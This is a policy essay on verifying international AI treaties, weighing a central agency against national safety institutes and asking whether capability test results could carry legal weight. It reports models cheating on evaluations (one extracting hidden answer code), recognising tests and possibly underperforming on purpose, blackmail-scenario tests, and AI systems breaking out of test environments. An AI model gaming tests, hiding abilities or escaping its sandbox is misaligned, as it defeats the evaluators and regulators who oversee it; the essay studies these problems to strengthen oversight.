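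But the IAEA has an easier task in one respect, because nuclear material is physical. The agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to check that nobody has moved it. Cameras cannot show whether an AI model is dangerous, so someone has to test it, and few people can do this well. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff in total. A new agency would have to compete for these people with the companies and the institutes.

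Chips are much more like nuclear material than AI models are, because inspectors can count them, seal them and measure their electricity use without understanding the latest models. It would therefore make sense to give chip inspections to a central agency and model testing to national institutes. The two main treaty designs already tend toward this division. Scholefield and colleagues would leave testing to the institutes, but suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. Scher and colleagues give the central body some tests, but mainly to help it decide whether the compute limits are still low enough.

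A central agency would also depend partly on governments. MIRI's technical body would rely on countries' own intelligence for much of its information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how governments could check limits on research, describes a verification body that some of the signatory countries would staff. An institute employee on loan to such a body might feel much the same pressure from their government as before.

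Some writers want the new body to build models as well. Miotti and Wasil propose a multinational laboratory that would do so, and others have called for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. The term is so vague that RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind it. A shared laboratory might attract talented staff, but it would need an outside body to test its models. Scholefield and colleagues sensibly do not exempt an international laboratory from their proposed treaty.

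The institutes' main advantage is that they already have staff, test software and agreements with developers, whereas governments would have to negotiate a new agency's powers, budget and location before it could test anything. The IAEA is a precedent for setting up the technical body before the main treaty. It was established in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty strengthened its role in 1968. The institutes could similarly test models and agree on methods for years before governments gave their results legal force.

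The network has no staff or authority of its own, so treaty negotiators would be more likely to name particular institutes as official testers than to give the network new powers.

### American opposition

The US government opposes global rules for AI, so a binding treaty has little chance in the near future. Nobel laureates and former heads of state supported a 2025 call for international "red lines" on AI. Its organisers suggested that countries could agree on prohibitions by 2026 and later turn them into a treaty, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* judged that the call was unlikely to change much, largely because of American opposition.

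The objection badly weakens the designs that need the United States from the start. Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They describe a six-stage path that begins with joint declarations and a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. The two governments would then warn each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The American and Chinese plans to discuss test methods would fit near the beginning of this path, a long way from a treaty.

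Countries could make a smaller treaty without the United States, agreeing to block the sale of an advanced model until one of their institutes had tested it. American developers would have a good reason to cooperate, because they want to sell to Europe, Japan and Canada. Ho and colleagues point to aviation, where countries can close their airspace to flights from places that fail to meet international standards.

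Such a treaty would regulate sales but not development, so it would not cover a model like Mythos 5.1 that was not on sale in the member countries, or one that a developer uses only internally. The US government could also forbid a company to hand over a model for testing, which would force the company to leave the member countries' markets. Members that enforced the rule strictly would lose access to useful technology.

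The trade sanction in Trager and colleagues' proposal is stronger but harder to use. It could apply to any goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country. If the United States were uncertified, this could in principle include an American car whose designers had used an American model. Customs officers could not tell by inspecting the car whether a model had been used, and a ban on a large share of American exports would start a trade war. A ban on the models themselves would be easier to enforce and a more credible threat.

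Opinion in the United States could change after a serious accident. Scholefield and colleagues expect people to react to harm more readily than to warnings, so they want incident reporting to start before any treaty. The October letter partly supports this view, since the scientists wrote it after several AI systems had broken out of their test environments. But those incidents did not persuade the White House to accept more than a voluntary accord.

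### China's absence from the network

China does not belong to the network, and in early 2025 it had no official national institute. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work, including the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Under a treaty, China could name one of them, or a new body, as its official tester without joining the network.

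Scientists from China and Western countries have continued to agree on some risks. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned at a meeting in London in April 2026 that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skills could gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and they called on countries to work together against this. Their agreement does not bind the Chinese government, but it suggests that technical experts on both sides see at least some of the same dangers.

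Trust is a harder problem. Britain might accept an American institute's judgment that a model is safe, but the United States and China would be unlikely to accept such a judgment from each other's institutes. Mutual recognition is therefore a realistic basis for a treaty among allies but a poor one for a treaty between rivals. MIRI's proposal addresses this distrust by requiring inspectors from both countries to approve a training run, though either country could then hold up the other's work for commercial or political reasons.

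A treaty could use different methods for different pairs of countries. Allies could rely on each other's tests, while the United States and China could begin with what they can check from outside, such as the number and location of large data centres. These checks would make a very large training run harder to hide, and neither side would have to let the other's experts examine its models. However, they would not show what those models could do.

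Leaving China out for now would make negotiations easier, but Ho and colleagues warn that starting with a small group may make it harder to persuade other countries to join later. China would have less reason to accept test methods and thresholds it had no part in choosing. The institutes could reduce this problem by consulting Chinese scientists on technical standards from the start, even if they shared no confidential results.

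### State secrets

Governments often exempt their armed forces and intelligence services from AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds such exemptions across its sample and gives the EU's AI Act as the clearest example. Separate rules may apply to military AI, but governments often do not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

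Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models in their treaty. If it excluded them, a government could avoid a failed test by moving a project from a company to its defence ministry. But including them would require more oversight than many governments allow at home, and few would let even an ally test a secret weapon system.

Commercial secrets cause a similar difficulty. The MIRI draft protects them by barring inspectors from taking data away from a training site and by allowing sensitive facilities to have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Countries would not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed. But the draft also requires the central body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Since developers would have to show the body their training code and data, it is hard to see how it could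 fully protect their secrets and still meet this requirement.

Testing by national institutes protects secrets well. If the American institute tests an American model, the code and weights can stay in the United States and other countries need to receive only the result. However, other governments then have less evidence that the result is genuine. A treaty can require more secrecy or more proof, but increasing one will usually reduce the other.

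Technology might eventually make the choice easier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests building checks into chips, which could confirm that a developer had followed the rules without revealing what it was working on. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that this and similar methods are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed funds for independent research on better technical checks (Fortune, 2024). Governments could fund this research without first agreeing on a treaty.

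Older weapons treaties are a mixed precedent. According to Ho and colleagues, negotiations over how to verify the Chemical Weapons Convention were difficult but succeeded, while similar efforts for the Biological Weapons Convention failed. AI resembles both cases in some ways, because large data centres are hard to hide but a model is a file that someone can copy.

### National testers and their own industry

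An institute that tests its own country's developers may be too lenient, because its government wants those companies to succeed and ministers control its budget. The reported halt to the American centre's public reviews shows how a government could withhold a bad result without asking testers to change it.

National testing is a normal way to regulate dangerous industries. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the country. But it would be unusual for other countries to depend on a national inspector's judgement with no way to check it, which is roughly how the institute-based treaty would work.

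The best remedy is probably to combine that treaty with certification. Institutes would test models, and a small international body would examine the institutes. It could check whether an institute had enough staff, used sound methods and was free to report a failure, without seeing the models. If a government suppressed a result, the country could lose its certificate, and other countries would no longer have to accept its tests. International bodies already assess national rules in aviation and finance, and sometimes how well governments enforce them.

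Certification would be better at catching a weak institute than at catching a single dishonest result. For the most powerful models, a treaty could therefore let a second country's institute repeat a few of the tests. The second institute should not be able to block a model by itself, because governments might use that power to delay foreign competitors. It could instead have the right to publish its disagreement and require the home institute to answer. For American models, the US government would have to promise not to keep the second institute out. It reportedly kept the British institute out in September 2026.

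## Whether test results could carry legal weight

For a test result to carry legal weight, another institute must be able to reproduce it, and a government must be willing to accept it even when it counts against one of that government's own companies. A second institute's right to repeat a test would be of little use if competent institutes often got different results from the same model. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a single score is too unreliable to justify banning a model, though it could justify more tests or temporary precautions.

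### The choice of tasks

The American evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

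Here t is the time a task takes a person, and b is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

Whether test results could carry legal weight depends heavily on the tasks tested. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably under four hours, while METR's lowest estimate for an OpenAI model from June was 11.3 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such gaps that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real work. A developer could make the same argument in court, but it would be less convincing about a test of hacking,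 where the goal is usually clear and a real attacker can also check whether an attempt worked.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An estimate of 11.3 hours would become 14.5 to 16.6 hours, which could put a model over a legal limit of 16 hours. The speed of progress was much more certain, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a legal limit depends on the level a particular model has reached.

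A limit set at 10-minute tasks would also be a poor way to separate weaker models from stronger ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes.

### Elicitation and the harness

To act as an agent, a model needs a harness, software that gives it tools and manages its memory. The network's guidance lets evaluators adapt prompts to each model, but adapting the harness as well can greatly change a score.

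ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard one, which treats every company's models alike, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored at most 62.7%. In the other, which used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories, it scored up to 99.9%, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

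OpenAI had already found that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommended comparing models with the settings the company uses in its own products. ARC Prize prefers a minimal harness for comparisons between companies, which is also reasonable. But a law meant to limit what an attacker could do with a model should rely on tests run with the best harness available.

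Developers might be less helpful with testing if the results carried legal weight. OpenAI wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3, so it had a reason to look for settings that held its model back. If a high score could keep the model off the market, the company would have a reason not to mention those settings.

A pass might also not stay valid for long. Claude Opus 5 first scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed all the levels in Nvidia's harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A model could pass a legal test and later exceed the limit because another company wrote better software for it.

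Changing software does not always matter this much. When METR (2026) moved its tests to the UK institute's Inspect software and adopted a new set of tasks, its new estimates for 14 models generally fell within the old margins of error, though those margins were wide.

### Scoring

In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

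Each scoring rule has a weakness. Stealing an answer does not prove that a model can write the program, but it does show some skill at getting around security, which may worry a regulator more. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Even if two institutes chose the same rule, their reviewers might disagree about which attempts were cheating.

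### Models that recognise tests

Two institutes could make all the same choices and both be wrong, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid restrictions, or behave better than usual on a test of its conduct.

There are clear signs of the second problem. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of tests of their conduct. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that it recognised the tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to reflect how the model would behave in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

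Researchers can sometimes suppress the internal signals associated with a model recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with one model and found a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour, according to a system card that Ivanov quotes. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which many institutes do not have. Test recognition may also be increasing. In November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi.

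A law should give more weight to a test result that shows a dangerous ability than to one that shows none, because a model can hide an ability it has. It cannot easily fake an ability it lacks, provided the evaluators have ruled out cheating and memorised answers.

### A model near the limit

A treaty could, for example, ban models with a 50% time horizon above 16 hours. Most treaty designs set their thresholds by compute, but a limit on ability would be more directly related to the danger.

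GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours, under METR's usual scoring rule, is below this limit, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. Because that range includes the limit, the model has neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a scale where each doubling is an equal step, there is a 25–30% chance that the true figure is above the 16-hour limit.

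A rule on the burden of proof would settle the case without improving the measurement. The table is based on the assumption that proof requires the whole interval to be on one side of the limit.

| How cheating counts | Estimate (95% interval) | Regulator must prove the model is over the limit | Whichever is more likely | Developer must prove the model is under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours (5–40) | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
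| Discarded | 71 hours (13–11,400) | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Success | Over 270 hours (no interval given) | Unclear | Banned | Banned |

If other estimates had margins of the same proportions, a developer could prove that a model was under the limit only with an estimate below about 4.5 hours (16 × 11.3 ÷ 40). A regulator could prove that it was over the limit only with an estimate above about 36 hours (16 × 11.3 ÷ 5). Between these figures, whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. The best models would take about a year to cross this range at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original chart.

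Requiring developers to prove their models safe would stop more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. But it would also avoid a practical problem. Developers control access to their models, so if the regulator had to prove danger, a developer could benefit from giving institutes too little time or access to reach a clear result. As a compromise, the regulator could allow models with inconclusive results onto the market with extra safeguards while testing continued.

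The uncertainty has causes besides cheating. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra explains that METR had far fewer very long tasks than shorter ones, and more often had to guess how long the very long ones would take a person. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the limit in this example is at the edge of what those tasks could measure.

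Repeating the same few tasks would not help much. Evaluators would need more long tasks and people to attempt them. Three 16-hour attempts at each of 50 new tasks would take 2,400 hours and cost $240,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the abilities most relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

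### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Rough cost | What the network could start without new powers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocols | Months of drafting, then regular updates | All of it, as voluntary guidance |
| Blind retesting | $17,000–50,000 for each run of a test like ARC-AGI-3; at least one to two weeks for one like METR's | Retests of open-weight models |
| Accredited laboratories | Perhaps one full-time assessor for ten laboratories, plus the laboratories' own preparation | A trial round without legal effect |
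| Several kinds of evidence | Up to eleven weeks for a detailed review of one developer | A common format for explaining decisions |

#### Fixed protocols

A protocol would settle the important choices before anyone saw a result. It would specify the tasks, harness, model settings, number of attempts, how to treat cheating and how to calculate the margin of error. It should also specify the exact model version. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five published figures after launching Astra and told Fortune that most results vary by a few percentage points with the version, harness and run.

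A fixed harness can soon become outdated and make models look weaker than they are. Institutes could therefore test each model twice, once in a standard harness and once in the best one they can find, and apply the legal limit to the higher score. ARC Prize already plans to publish results from both of its harnesses. Astra's best runs in the two harnesses cost about $45,000 together, which even the American centre could afford. The network could write such a protocol next, since its members already plan to agree on further practices for testing agents.

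#### Blind retesting

In a blind retest, a second institute would follow the same protocol without knowing the first's result, so it could not adjust its method until the results matched. The test questions should also be secret. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on hidden data and scores them by a common method, according to MeriTalk. The programme began with models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

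Two institutes would need access to the same model to compare their test results, and the network cannot guarantee that access. Its members could start with an open-weight model and publish how much their results differ. Lawmakers would then know how large a margin to leave around a legal limit.

Independent estimates can agree. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without written reasoning at between 8 minutes and an hour, which is consistent with the UK institute's estimate of 30 minutes. But the UK institute used only mathematics problems, and the outside estimate's range is so wide that agreement was fairly likely.

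#### Accredited laboratories

An accreditation body would check private laboratories much as a treaty's certification body would check institutes. The cost in the table is based on the assumption that an assessor spends four weeks a year on each laboratory.

Independence is a problem even for respected evaluators. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. Accreditation rules could forbid such terms. They could also have an independent expert examine secret test questions when a developer challenges a result, so the questions would not have to be made public.

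Governments would have to pass laws before an accredited laboratory's result could bind anyone. In the meantime, the network could organise a trial in which every laboratory tested the same models. One of these could be a model trained to hide an ability during tests. A laboratory that failed to find the ability would learn that its methods can miss hidden abilities.

#### Several kinds of evidence

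METR reached a firmer conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol than its time-horizon estimates alone could support. It used other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. An institute could similarly combine test scores with expert judgement, incident records and evidence of how people use a model. An error in one test would then be less likely to decide the outcome.

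However, developers own much of the best evidence. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports that METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal research data to review how much AI was speeding up the company's work. That is more than twice the 30 days the US government requests before a release, so such a review would work better as a yearly check on a developer than as a check on every model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

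A broad judgement also makes it easier for a government to favour a domestic company. Institutes could limit this by publishing in advance which kinds of evidence they would consider, then explaining in writing how they weighed that evidence. The network could agree on a common format for these explanations and try it first on an open-weight model. Members could test such a model without giving its developer a right to remove anything from the report.
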